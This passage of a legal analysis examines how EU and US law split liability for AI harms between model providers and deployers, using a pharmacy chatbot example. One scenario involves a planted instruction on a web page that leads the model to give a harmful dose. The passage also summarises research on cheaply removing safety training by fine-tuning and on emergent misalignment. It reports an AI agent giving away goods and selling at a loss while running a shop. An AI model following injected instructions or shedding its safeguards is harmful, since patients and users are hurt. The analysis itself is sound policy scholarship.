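Even good documentation can fail to reach the deployer, because Article 53 only requires the model provider to give it to businesses that integrate the model. A pharmacy that bought a finished assistant from a software company would have no right to it under that article. The software company would have to supply detailed instructions for use only if the assistant were high-risk. Providers can lack information too. IBM and Writer told the researchers that they lacked data from deployers on how much people use their models and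 for what purposes.

### Control, foreseeability, benefit and capability

Teichmann finds four principles behind the Act's division of duties. A company should have more responsibility if it controls the relevant part of the AI, can foresee the harm, benefits from the product, or has the skills and resources to prevent the harm. All but the benefit principle closely resemble the test for the least-cost avoider. Teichmann compares the benefit principle to the polluter-pays rule, which is mainly about fairness, although it can also discourage a company from expanding a risky business.

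| Principle | Failure A: new model version | Failure B: old leaflets, no pharmacist |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Provider, which released the version | Pharmacy |
| Foreseeability | Provider knew of the change; pharmacy knew that people would ask about doses | Pharmacy |
| Benefit | Both | Both |
| Capability | Only the provider can repair the model; either can test it | Pharmacy |

Teichmann argues that under these principles no company can escape responsibility by blaming another. That holds for failure B. In failure A, however, each company can point to something the other knew, and Teichmann doesn't rank or weight the principles. They are a sensible checklist for a legislator, but they won't settle a dispute between two firms that both score well on some of them.

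Agents make these duties even harder to divide. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes an AI system with clear boundaries, fairly stable risks and distinct roles for the companies around it. But an agent chooses its own steps over a long task, and some risks appear only when a particular deployer gives it particular tools. The model's provider can't fully foresee those risks.

The main example is a vending machine business that Anthropic had its model Claude run. In the first trial, at Anthropic's office, the agent sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked for them. An improved version did much better there, but then lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The provider had tested the improved agent on the same job and still couldn't predict how it would behave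 with different people.

This is one experiment with small sums, and a deployer could have prevented much of the loss with a spending limit. The Act's requirement that high-risk systems be appropriately accurate is a harder problem, because many agents' tasks have no single correct result. A maximum dose can be right or wrong, but if an agent managing a pharmacy's stock cancels a slow-selling medicine to save money and a patient then can't get it, there may be no agreed standard for calling the decision an error. Gardhouse and colleagues still think that providers can deal with some risks, such as leaks of sensitive training data, most efficiently in the model itself.

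### Failures A and B under the Act

In failure A, the provider must update its documentation when it replaces the model, but Article 53 doesn't specify a notice period or a right to stay on the old version. If the provider knew that the new version got doses wrong and said nothing, the pharmacy has good grounds to complain to the AI Office. If the provider never checked, it probably hasn't breached the Act, so the Act doesn't require the precaution that would most likely have prevented the overdose, which was to run a few hundred test questions before release.

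A high-risk classification would improve the pharmacy's position from August 2028. The pharmacy could insist on a written agreement covering test access and notice of new versions, which a small customer could hardly negotiate today, and the provider would risk a fine for refusing. This protection isn't certain either, because the Omnibus allows the Commission to limit many high-risk duties, including those in Article 25, where product safety laws already provide equivalent protection. Medical device law is one of the laws the Commission may consider, and it has until August 2027 to decide the details.

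In failure B, relying on old leaflets would probably breach the high-risk duties on risk management and input data, and removing the pharmacist would probably breach those on human oversight. If the chain is small enough to qualify for the lower limit and has a turnover of €20 million, it would face a fine of up to €600,000. A €14,000 human check would then pay for itself if it cut the chance of the maximum fine by more than about 2.3 percentage points, even before counting damages.

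None of those duties binds the pharmacy in December 2026, and none ever will if its assistant is not a medical device. Removing the pharmacist may be negligent under national law, but it doesn't currently breach the AI Act, so the patient can't cite a breach of the Act against the pharmacy.

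## Defective software under the EU Product Liability Directive

An AI Act fine does not compensate the injured patient, but from 9 December 2026 she will have a better claim of her own. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) holds manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. The 1985 directive that it replaces left unclear whether software was a product.

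### Start date and national laws

As originally worded, the new directive covered products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the old directive continued to cover those placed on the market before that date. An assistant launched on 9 December would have fallen under neither. In May 2026 the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved the new directive's cutoff one day earlier. An assistant launched before 9 December stays under the old rules unless it is later changed so much that it counts as a new product.

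A directive tells member states what laws to pass, and an injured person generally can't enforce it directly against a private company. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, and it applies from 9 December, according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026). No other large member state had finished by August, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith. Italy, Poland and the Netherlands had drafts, France had a working group, and Spain had made no known public progress. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished.

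If Spain misses the deadline, a patient there may have to sue under the old law, although courts must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can. With a few exceptions, member states may not make their rules stricter or more lenient than the directive, so its text is a good guide to what national laws will eventually contain.

### What the terms mean

| Term | Meaning in the directive | In the pharmacy example |
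|---|---|---|
| Product | Any movable thing, electricity, digital manufacturing files and software | The assistant, and probably the model too |
| Manufacturer | Whoever develops or makes a product (even for its own use), has one made, or puts its own name on one | The pharmacy and the provider |
| Related service | A digital service without which the product couldn't perform one of its functions | The provider's API, on one view |
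| Component | Any item or related service integrated into a product or connected with it | The model, although providers may dispute this |
| Manufacturer's control | The manufacturer adds or changes a component itself, consents to someone else doing so, or is able to supply updates | The pharmacy connected the model, and the provider can update it |

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court assesses expected safety from the standpoint of the public at large rather than the injured person. It considers how the manufacturer presented the product, who was likely to use it and how, and whether the product could learn after launch. If the manufacturer keeps control of the product after launch, the court judges the product as it was when that control ended.

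Warnings don't make an otherwise defective product safe. The directive's preamble says a manufacturer can't avoid liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect. So the pharmacy is unlikely to avoid liability by putting a line under each answer telling users to check the facts, as Anthropic requires its customers to do. But a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists.

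### Whether a wrong answer can be a product defect

The biggest obstacle for a patient harmed by a chatbot's medical advice is recital 13, in the directive's explanatory preamble. It excludes information from the meaning of "product", so the rules don't apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. In *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, an expert opinion for the German parliament, Wagner (2026) concludes that nobody can claim under product liability law for a chatbot's medical advice, even if it was grossly wrong and damaged someone's health.

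Wagner, a law professor in Berlin, relies on the *Krone* case. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2021 that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product, mainly because the old directive didn't cover services. Wagner admits that this reasoning is weaker now that the new directive partly covers them, but thinks that recital 13 leads to the same result. He welcomes that result because the concept of a defect gives courts no proper way to weigh freedom of information against rights such as privacy and reputation.

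There is a good case against this reading. The recital's examples are files whose content already exists, whereas a chatbot composes its answer when the software runs, and the same recital states that software can cause damage "through its execution". Recital 17 treats the traffic data in a navigation system as a potential component, although such data mostly does harm by misleading the driver. A smoke alarm also only gives information, yet recital 33 allows a court to find it defective if it fails to warn. Balancing rights matters a great deal when a chatbot defames someone, but the directive doesn't compensate for a damaged reputation, and a chatbot's answer about the maximum dose of a painkiller raises hardly any conflict between rights.

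Wagner's reading could also make liability depend on whether a person reads the output. A machine that dispensed tablets according to the model's answer could be a defective product, while a screen that showed the patient the same number would not be. That seems a poor rule, but no court has yet interpreted the new directive. Until the Court of Justice settles the question, a careful lawyer would add a negligence claim, which the directive still allows.

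### Whether the model is a component

The directive doesn't mention AI models, so whether a model reached through an API is a component of the pharmacy's assistant is also open to argument. The definition of a component is wide enough to cover the model, since it includes intangible items. Recital 13 treats software as a product whether it sits on a device or runs in the cloud. Even if a court saw the API as a service, it would be a related service, because the assistant can't answer anything without it. Recital 17's examples of related services include a voice-assistant service for controlling other products.

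A provider could argue that the directive does not cover its model because recital 13 names providers of AI systems as manufacturers but does not name providers of AI models, and the AI Act, which the recital cites, distinguishes between the two. But the recital mentions AI system providers only as one example of software developers, and a model answering questions on a server is running software. The argument is somewhat stronger for a downloadable file of model weights, because a court might compare the file to source code, which the recital excludes.

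The provider could also argue that it sells a service, and the directive doesn't apply to "services as such". But under Recital 17, a digital service that a manufacturer builds into its product should count as a component, because it can determine the product's safety as much as a physical part does.

Under Article 8, a component's maker is liable if the component became part of the product within the control of the product's manufacturer. The third argument is that the pharmacy hardly controls a model that the provider can replace overnight, but the Directive defines control so that consenting to the integration is enough. Under Recital 18, a manufacturer doesn't consent merely by making a connection technically possible or recommending certain brands. The pharmacy did far more than that, because it wrote the software that calls the model. Its consent to the new version in failure A is less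 clear, but a court would probably find that it consented, because it accepted terms that allow updates and the definition expressly mentions updates.

The provider might not benefit from showing that the model was integrated outside the pharmacy's control. Under Recital 36, if a component was integrated outside the control of the product's manufacturer, the injured person should still be able to sue the component's maker, provided that the component is itself a product. The pharmacy might then escape liability for the model, leaving the provider to pay alone.

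A court is more likely than not to treat the model as a component. The German government's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a bill introduced in February, also supports this reading. It makes the maker of a product and the maker of its defective component both liable, and its definition of a component includes related services.

### When the pharmacy is a manufacturer

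The pharmacy is a manufacturer because it developed its own assistant. It would also be a manufacturer if it had hired a software company to build the assistant, or had bought a finished assistant and put its own name on it. Developing a tool that only its own pharmacists use would also make it a manufacturer.

If the pharmacists instead use another company's assistant under that company's name, the pharmacy is just a professional user, and a patient who gets the wrong dose can sue it only for breach of contract or negligence. If the pharmacy offers that company's assistant to shoppers on its website, it is probably a distributor. A distributor is liable only if the patient can't identify a responsible company in the EU and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of her request.

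Strict liability can therefore depend on whose logo the patient sees. According to Recital 36, a business that puts its name on a product gives the impression of taking responsibility for it. Holding that business liable may be fair to the patient, but the logo doesn't affect which company can prevent a wrong dose. A pharmacy can have a pharmacist check an assistant's answers just as easily whether the assistant carries the vendor's brand or the pharmacy's own.

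### The patient's claim, step by step

Any natural person who suffers damage can sue, whether or not they have a contract with the defendant. Anyone who takes over the injured person's claim by law or contract, such as a health insurer that has paid for treatment, can also sue.

The damage must be death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, or loss of property or data. Property used only for work doesn't count, nor does any data used for professional purposes. If an AI agent deletes a shopper's family photos, she can claim the cost of recovering them, but a pharmacy can't claim for its stock records. Purely economic loss, privacy violations and discrimination aren't enough on their own. A customer who loses her savings on a chatbot's investment tip would have to claim under another law, and so would a pharmacy that wants the provider to pay for lost sales.

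In court, the patient must present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, such as a screenshot of the answer and her hospital records. The defendant must then disclose the relevant evidence it has, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The defendant may also have to compile a new document from its records. Only defendants have this duty, so a patient who sues only the pharmacy may never see the provider's test results. This gives her a strong reason to sue both.

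She must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the court has to presume a defect in any of these cases:

- The defendant fails to disclose evidence that it has to disclose.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage, as when a glass bottle explodes in normal use.

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes the causal link. Liver damage after an overdose of painkillers should qualify.

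Another presumption helps the patient in technically complex cases. If proof remains excessively difficult despite the disclosure, she only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of complexity. She doesn't have to explain how the AI's characteristics make her case harder to prove. The threshold may vary between countries, since Reed Smith found less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties" in the Finnish and Swedish drafts.

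The defendant can rebut each of these presumptions. Wagner points out that this creates a contradiction when a product breaches a safety rule. Under Article 7, a product that lacks the safety required by law is defective, but under Article 10 a court only presumes this, so the defendant could still prove otherwise. Wagner expects that the Court of Justice will have to decide which article applies.

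In the earlier negligence example, a provider saved money by skipping its tests if claimants won fewer than 44% of cases. Claimants should win more often under the new Directive, because they can get the provider's records and don't have to prove carelessness.

### The defences

A manufacturer normally is not liable if the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. It can't use this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a related service within its control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. In failure A, the provider therefore can't avoid liability by arguing that the model was not defective when it first sold access.

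A manufacturer is also not liable if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. Germany keeps this defence, but Finland will continue to exclude it. According to Wagner, no German manufacturer is known to have succeeded with it in 40 years. It is even less promising for an AI provider, because everyone in the industry knows that models can produce fluent but false statements.

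The maker of a component has its own defence if the defect in the finished product comes from the product's design or from instructions the product's manufacturer gave the component's maker. The pharmacy sends the model instructions with every question, so a provider may try to use the part of the defence about instructions. The wording of that part fits a specification for building a component better than a message to a finished model, but the design defence will often cover the same facts.

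The court may reduce the patient's compensation if she was partly to blame. The paper leaflet in her box of tablets presumably gives the correct limit, and the pharmacy would argue that she should have read it. She could reply that people use a medicines assistant so that they don't have to read the leaflet. She has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Her claim normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear.

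### How the companies settle up

If both companies are liable, the patient can collect the full €1,000,000 from either. If the provider is based outside the EU, she can also sue its importer or authorised representative. Neither a contract nor a ceiling in national law can reduce what a liable company owes her under the directive.

The company that paid can then seek recourse from the other, but the directive leaves the details to national law. Under the German bill, each company's share depends on the circumstances, especially which company mainly caused the harm, "soweit nichts anderes bestimmt ist" (unless otherwise provided). That phrase appears to let the companies agree on different shares by contract.

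The directive specifically allows a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product to waive, by contract, its right of recourse against that company. To qualify, the software company and any linked companies must together have fewer than 50 employees and an annual turnover or balance sheet of at most €10 million. Recital 54 justifies this as support for innovation by small software firms. The waiver doesn't reduce the injured person's compensation as long as the manufacturer of the finished product can pay.

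OpenAI and Anthropic are far too big to qualify for this exception. The pharmacy could argue that the exception would be pointless if big providers could get much the same protection from a liability cap. The provider would reply that the directive bans only limits that affect the injured person and otherwise leaves recourse to national law. On this view, the exception only ensures that small suppliers can get a valid waiver in every member state.

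The provider's argument fits the text better, but the cap could still fail for other reasons. For example, if German law governs the contract, German courts review standard terms even between businesses.

The directive exempts suppliers who provide free and open-source software non-commercially. If the pharmacy built its assistant on a free and open-source model from a university, the pharmacy would be liable for the model's defects and couldn't recover from the university under these rules. The exemption doesn't apply if the supplier charges for the software, or takes personal data in return and uses it for anything other than improving the software's security or compatibility.

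### The three failures

The table assumes that a wrong answer can be a defect, that the model is a component and that the patient's claim is worth €1,000,000. The contract's cap is still €60,000.

| Failure | Liable to the patient | Final payer under the German bill's default | Final payer under the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: new model version | Both | Provider | Pharmacy bears at least €940,000 if she sues it; if she sues the provider, the result depends on the indemnity |
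| B: old leaflets, no pharmacist | Pharmacy | Pharmacy | Pharmacy |
| C: planted instruction | Probably both | Shared | As in failure A, but with a stronger case for the indemnity |

In failure A, the pharmacy changed nothing, but it is still liable because a manufacturer is liable for the defective components it integrates. It will often pay first, since the patient knows its name and can sue it locally. Under the German default, it should then recover everything or nearly everything from the provider, but the cap would limit this to €60,000. If the patient sues the provider instead, the provider pays first, and who ultimately bears the loss depends on whether the customer's indemnity covers the provider's own mistake.

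In failure B, the model repeated the leaflet accurately, so it probably wasn't defective. Even if it was, the provider could blame the design of the pharmacy's assistant. The pharmacy therefore compensates the patient and bears the final cost, as it should. But Wagner's objection is also strongest here, because the wrong number came from the content of a file, much as in the newspaper case. If a court agreed with him, the patient would have to sue for negligence, which should be fairly easy to prove against a pharmacy that stopped checking the answers.

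In failure C, the attacker's part in the overdose doesn't reduce what either company owes the patient. A security weakness can itself be a defect. The patient would argue that the assistant was unsafe because it read untrusted pages, and that the model was unsafe because it followed instructions on them. Gray Swan's scores could help her against the provider of a model that attackers nearly always defeat. A safer rival model is some evidence of the safety that people can reasonably expect, though it doesn't prove a defect. Whichever company pays could also seek recourse from the attacker if the attacker were identified, but in practice the two companies have to divide the loss between them.

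### What this does to each company's incentives

The German default rule would give both companies good reasons to take care, because a company that skips a precaution will have done more to cause the harm and is likely to bear more of the loss. That puts it closer to Shavell's negligence rule than to the fixed splits that failed in the two-party calculation. It is less precise than Shavell's rule, since a court looking at causes may not compare the costs of the precautions.

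Contracts can undo much of this. If the pharmacy has given the provider a valid, uncapped indemnity, the provider pays the patient, recovers the money from the pharmacy, and bears only what the pharmacy can't pay. In the earlier example, testing cost €22,000 and cut the chance of a €1,000,000 loss by four percentage points. If the pharmacy can pay the whole claim, testing saves the provider nothing. If the pharmacy has only €200,000, the provider bears the other €800,000, and testing saves it €32,000 on average.

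For a single customer, the provider would therefore test only if the customer had less than €450,000. It has more reason to protect the patients of a nearly insolvent pharmacy than those of a healthy one, although the tests prevent as many injuries at both. A big provider with thousands of customers is bound to have some that are short of money, so the directive gives it a reason to test that it wouldn't have if patients could sue only the pharmacy. A lawsuit can also make the provider's test records public and put off other customers, and an indemnity doesn't make up for that.

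The pharmacy's incentives are stronger because it is strictly liable for a model that it can't inspect. Before it signs a contract, it should insist on test reports and notice of new versions. A small pharmacy on standard terms probably won't get them, and it then bears the losses from the provider's mistakes, with all its assets at risk.

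## When changing a model makes a business answerable as its maker

The pharmacy in the running example pays for access to a model and doesn't change it. Many other businesses train a model on their own records or connect it to software that can place orders. If the result hurts someone, the original maker can argue that it didn't make the system that caused the harm. A change big enough to support that argument is a substantial modification, and whoever makes one takes on some or all of the maker's duties or liability. The EU AI Act, the Product Liability Directive and the AI LEAD Act each set a different threshold for what counts as one.

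### The AI Act's one-third threshold

The AI Act doesn't specify how much a business must change a general-purpose model to become its provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the business becomes a provider only if it makes a "significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The indicator of such a change is whether the business used more than a third as much computing power on it as the original provider used to train the model.

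Suppose the model has 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and its provider trained it on 25 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the total is about 3 × 10²⁵ operations and the threshold is 10²⁵. The pharmacy fine-tunes the model on 10,000 sample questions and answers of 500 tokens each, running through them three times. That comes to 15 million tokens, or 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations. The pharmacy would need about 560,000 times as much training to reach the threshold.

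A customer that doesn't know and can't estimate how many operations were used to train the original model may use a substitute threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations if the model poses systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ if it doesn't. For a model without systemic risk that was trained on 9 × 10²⁴ operations, the real threshold is 3 × 10²⁴, which is 90 times higher than the substitute. A customer could therefore become a provider because its supplier didn't disclose the original figure.

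The European Commission also treats control of the model's weights, the parameters that training adjusts, as potentially important in deciding whether the provider or the customer modified the model. Customers often fine-tune through an API, uploading examples while the provider does the training on its own servers. In that case, the original provider may remain the model's only provider, however much training the customer orders.

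A business whose changes make it answerable as a model's maker mainly has to document those changes and the data it added. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the business takes on the full safety duties for such models and must notify the European Commission. It then also faces the enforcement powers that took effect in August 2026, which include evaluating models and restricting market access (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

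In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission expects businesses that modify a model to become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". It adds that the guidelines aren't binding and apply only to the AI Act, so a business that stays below the threshold for becoming a provider can still be liable for an injury under other laws.

### Changes to a finished system

The AI Act has a separate test for high-risk systems. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, explains that a change to one is substantial if it was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and either affects compliance with the high-risk rules or alters the intended purpose. (The paper belongs to a series that Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, among others, supported or advised.) Whoever makes a substantial change becomes the provider and must arrange a new assessment once the high-risk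 duties apply. The same is true of a business that gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose.

Changes are judged against the original assessment, so a vendor can reduce its customers' risk of becoming providers by planning for many kinds of change in it. General-purpose systems usually have no such assessment, which makes it harder to tell when a customer has changed a system's purpose.

Experts disagree even about cases that sound easy. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, think that a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system as soon as its personnel department uses ChatGPT for initial screening of a few job candidates, even if a person checks the result. They consider this rule clear and easy to avoid. Schnurr is unsure about a milder case, in which staff rank the candidates themselves but use a general assistant to summarise CVs, and worries that a low threshold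 could turn many ordinary users into providers. This worry seems justified, because a company can hardly carry out a conformity assessment every time an employee pastes in a CV. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

### The tests for liability

Under the Product Liability Directive, a business counts as a product's manufacturer if it substantially modifies the product outside the original manufacturer's control and supplies it or puts it into service. If product safety law already has a test for substantial modification, courts use it. Otherwise, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee in its risk assessment, and either create a new hazard or raise the risk. Schnurr quotes much the same test from the Commission's handbook on product rules.

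A business that modifies a product isn't liable for a defect in a part that its change didn't affect. This rule works well for a tractor with a new engine and its original brakes, but badly for a fine-tuned model, because the new training can alter the model's behaviour on any subject.

Hacker and Holweg want the directive and the AI Act to use the same test, so that a new provider is always a new manufacturer and vice versa. Businesses would then have to learn only one test. But if courts borrowed the compute threshold, a business that had removed a model's safeguards for a few hundred euros would not become its manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg avoid this by adding an assessment of the consequences, which the Commission has not adopted.

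The AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill, would make a deployer liable as a developer if it deliberately makes a substantial change to a product. A change is substantial, however little compute it uses, if it "was not authorized or reasonably anticipated by the developer" and it alters the product's purpose, use, function or design. Changes that only reduce a risk don't count. The original developer would escape strict liability only for harm "solely caused by" the change. It would stay liable, for example, if its model was already prone to giving wrong drug doses and the deployer made the problem worse.

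This gives developers an incentive not to study what customers might do to their models, because a developer that does will reasonably anticipate more changes, and fewer will then count as substantial. A usage policy that forbids customers to remove safeguards could even serve as evidence that the developer anticipated their removal. The bill partly fixes this by also making a deployer liable for intentional misuse.

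### Five changes compared

The pharmacy chain built its own assistant, so the directive already treats it as a manufacturer. The tests matter more to a second pharmacy that buys a finished assistant and keeps the vendor's name on it. The vendor designed the assistant to find leaflets, and it isn't high-risk. The table shows which changes would make the second pharmacy answerable as a maker.

| Change | AI Act: provider of the model | AI Act: provider of a high-risk system | Directive: manufacturer | AI LEAD Act: liable as developer |
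|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt (standing instructions) | No | Only if it creates a high-risk purpose | Probably not, unless a new purpose adds risk | Only if it creates a use the vendor neither allowed nor expected |
| Retrieval from company documents | No | Only if it creates a high-risk purpose | Probably not | Probably not, since vendors expect it |
| Light fine-tuning | Almost certainly not | Only if it creates a high-risk purpose | **Unclear**: depends on whether the risk rose and the vendor consented | No if the vendor offers fine-tuning; otherwise **unclear** |
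| Fine-tuning that weakens safety training | **Unclear**: far below the threshold, but may change systemic risk | Only if it creates a high-risk purpose | Probably, if the vendor didn't consent | **Unclear**: probably, unless the vendor foresaw it |
| Giving the model tools | **Unclear**: no training, but new capabilities | **Unclear** if the assistant takes on a high-risk task by itself | Probably, if the tools add a hazard the vendor didn't foresee or accept | Probably, if the vendor neither allowed nor expected it |

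Even one sentence in a system prompt can make a business answerable as a maker. If the second pharmacy instructs the assistant to recommend a dose for each patient, it may have turned a tool for finding leaflets into a medical device, although the instruction would not affect the compute calculation.

Hacker and Holweg discuss a retrieval case that closely resembles failure B, in which a maintenance assistant relies on outdated manuals and a worker gets hurt. They conclude that treating the business as a model provider would achieve little. Safety tests for models often compare an answer with the documents in the database, so an assistant that repeats an old manual would pass. Ordinary negligence law already gives the business a reason to update the manuals.

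Removing the pharmacist in failure B might also count as a change to the system, if the assistant were high-risk. Schnurr proposes that the Commission's guidance cover changes to human oversight as well as software. That makes sense, because a system that is safe when a pharmacist checks every answer can be dangerous without one.

All these tests are hardest to apply when a business gives a model tools. If the second pharmacy connects its assistant to the ordering system, the assistant can do things that no leaflet finder could, even though nobody has retrained the model. Schnurr adds that an agent pursuing a broader goal may end up performing a high-risk task that nobody decided to use it for. The AI Act's rule on changes of purpose assumes that someone made that decision.

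### What a small change can do

There is fairly strong evidence that cheap changes to a model can affect its safety. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reviews experiments in which researchers undid a model's safety training at low cost while largely preserving its abilities. In one study, researchers did this covertly to OpenAI's GPT-4 through its API. Another found that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. Hacker and Holweg cite work on "emergent misalignment", in which a little fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour in ways the people training it didn't expect.

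The accidental cases matter most for the pharmacy. Training the model on good answers about cough syrup could make it more likely to answer questions it used to refuse, and the pharmacy might never find out.

Small changes can also add capability. Williams and colleagues describe a study of techniques for improving a model after its main training. Most raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many by more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of what the original training cost.

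These experiments concern older models, and newer safeguards may be harder to remove. They also show what can happen to a model but don't measure how many people have been harmed as a result. Williams and colleagues call verifiable cases of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it is hard to trace an injury to a particular modification. Modified image generators have made fake images more realistic, but Williams and colleagues can't establish whether the fakes in press reports came from modified models.

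### Whether compute measures responsibility

On this evidence, compute is a poor measure of responsibility for harm. A change that uses 1% of the original training compute is more than thirty times too small to reach the one-third threshold, even if it improves the model as much as training with five times the compute would have. The threshold also excludes prompts, tools and document retrieval, because they involve no training.

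Compute has some advantages as a threshold. A business can calculate the figure before it starts, and a big training run usually involves a lot of new data, which authors and regulators may want to know about. The European Commission chose a relative threshold to avoid disadvantaging people who modify small models, since the same change takes more compute on a larger model. It concedes that few modifications currently qualify, and may revise its approach.

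One alternative is to treat every fine-tuned model as substantially modified until tests show that the risk hasn't risen. Hacker and Holweg reject this as too burdensome. If 10,000 businesses each had to spend €10,000 on a full evaluation, the total would be €100 million, mostly for changes that do no harm. They would keep the compute threshold and add a short, structured risk review. A business would become a provider if it crossed the threshold or found a major risk. The weakness is that the business reviews itself, and the pharmacy with the cough syrup data would probably find no major risk.

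When customers fine-tune through an API, the provider can often test more cheaply than they can, because it can run one set of safety questions on every customer's version and compare the results with the original model. The customer still has to test what the provider can't know about, such as doses for the medicines it sells. Hacker and Holweg recommend that both companies test, and suggest keeping a copy of the unmodified model. If the modified model gives a dangerous answer to a question the original answers safely, the modification is the likely cause. Models can answer the same question differently each time, so one comparison isn't enough, but a few hundred would be useful evidence in a dispute.

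The compute threshold is therefore an acceptable way to decide who has to write documentation. But a court deciding who should pay for an overdose would do better to consider how the change to the model affected the risk, and which company could have noticed that effect.

### Who should guard against risky changes

Williams and colleagues consider three policies, which governments could combine. One is to regulate modifiers directly, so that an authority could act against a business that removed a safeguard instead of relying on the original developer to do so. But there are many modifiers. The model-sharing website Hugging Face hosted over 900,000 models by the paper's count, many apparently modified versions of others. Compliance would also cost small firms proportionately more, and many modifiers don't know enough about the original model to recognise the damage they have done.

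Another policy is to make the original developer guard against modification, for example by checking who its customers are, limiting what they can change, or leaving a safety margin in its tests for later improvements. Many developers already do some of this. But a developer responsible for its customers' changes may ban useful changes, or store and search customers' conversations. It also can't predict everything that customers will try. And a company could avoid rules on its own training by having a subsidiary do the forbidden part.

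Governments could also rely on existing law, perhaps clarifying how negligence applies and publishing voluntary guidance. This approach targets only harm that happens. But injured people would struggle to prove which company was careless, and court decisions come slowly.

Williams and colleagues favour voluntary guidance together with duties on original developers, and would regulate modifiers later if enough harm occurred. Even then, the rules would cover only modifiers of already regulated models who had knowingly weakened safeguards or had other reasons to think the risk had become unacceptable. Those modifiers would have to register and show that the risk was under control.

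Starting with the original developer fits the finding by Laufer and colleagues that a weak rule for the specialist alone can backfire. But the proposal does little about accidents. A pharmacy that unknowingly weakens its model has no reason to suspect a problem, so it escapes the duties. The original developer would have to warn customers that harmless data can have this effect, and a pharmacy that ignored the warning would find it much harder to deny negligence.

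### Models that anyone can download

Most precautions an original developer can take depend on keeping control of the model. A developer that publishes the weights gives up that control. It can't see what people do with their copies, correct faults in them or take them back.

Who can prevent failure A changes when a pharmacy runs its own copy of the model. The model stays the same until the pharmacy replaces it, so the pharmacy can test a new version for as long as it likes before switching. If it has the expertise, it can also find and repair faults more easily than an API customer, because it has better access to the model.

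According to the European Commission, a licence doesn't qualify for the AI Act's exemption for free and open-source models if it bans commercial use or requires extra permission above a certain number of users. A developer can also use its licence to pass the provider's role to another business. If the developer first supplies the model outside the EU and clearly excludes use in the EU, a business that still builds the model into a product for the EU market becomes the model's provider. A pharmacy that did this could have to document training it knows nothing about, even if it hadn't changed the model's parameters.

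Licences commonly disclaim liability too, which may stop the pharmacy from recovering its losses from the developer. The disclaimer doesn't bind the patient, but the directive's exemption for non-commercial open-source software may still defeat her claim. If the exemption doesn't apply, a court would probably judge the model as it was on the day of release, when the developer lost control of it. She would have to argue that a model with easily removable safeguards was defective when released.

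That argument might succeed. A car isn't defective just because its owner can take out the brakes, but an owner has to do that deliberately, whereas fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can remove a model's safeguards by accident. She might have a stronger case under the AI LEAD Act, because the bill covers products that are unreasonably dangerous when "used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". Published experiments have shown for years that fine-tuning can remove safeguards, so a developer could hardly call it unforeseeable.

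The main reason to hold the original developer liable is that victims may be unable to recover their losses from the people who modified the model. Suppose thousands of people modify an open model, and ten of them each cause €1 million of harm. Four are anonymous and the other six have €50,000 each, so the victims recover €300,000 out of €10 million. If the developer could have halved the harm by spending €2 million on stronger safeguards, the spending would have prevented €5 million of harm, but a developer with no liability would have saved nothing by it.

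But a developer that had to cover the whole shortfall would still owe almost €5 million after taking that care, and it may earn nothing from a model it gives away. Most of the benefit goes to the researchers, small firms and hospitals that use the model for free. The developer would therefore withhold some models that are worth releasing, and those users would be left with API providers and their standard terms.

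Holding the developer liable for negligence at release seems better than holding it fully responsible for every modified copy. The developer can test cheap modifications before publishing and withhold a model that becomes dangerous too easily. Under a negligence rule, it would owe damages for harm from risks that a reasonable test would have revealed. A person hurt by a modification whose danger no such test would have revealed could sue only the modifier, if she can identify them.

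## How courts divide responsibility between the maker and the user of a model

Few American statutes assign liability for AI, and most proposals are still bills. A judge deciding whether a model provider is liable for an overdose will therefore probably start from the rules courts already apply to suppliers whose products become part of other companies' products. Most of those rules come from lawsuits over things like factory machines and asbestos.

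### When the maker of a part is liable

The standard version of the rule is section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of American product law that courts often adopt. It makes a component's maker liable for harm from the finished product if the component was itself defective and the defect caused the harm. Even if the component was not defective, its maker is liable if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product's design, and the integration made the product defective and caused the harm.

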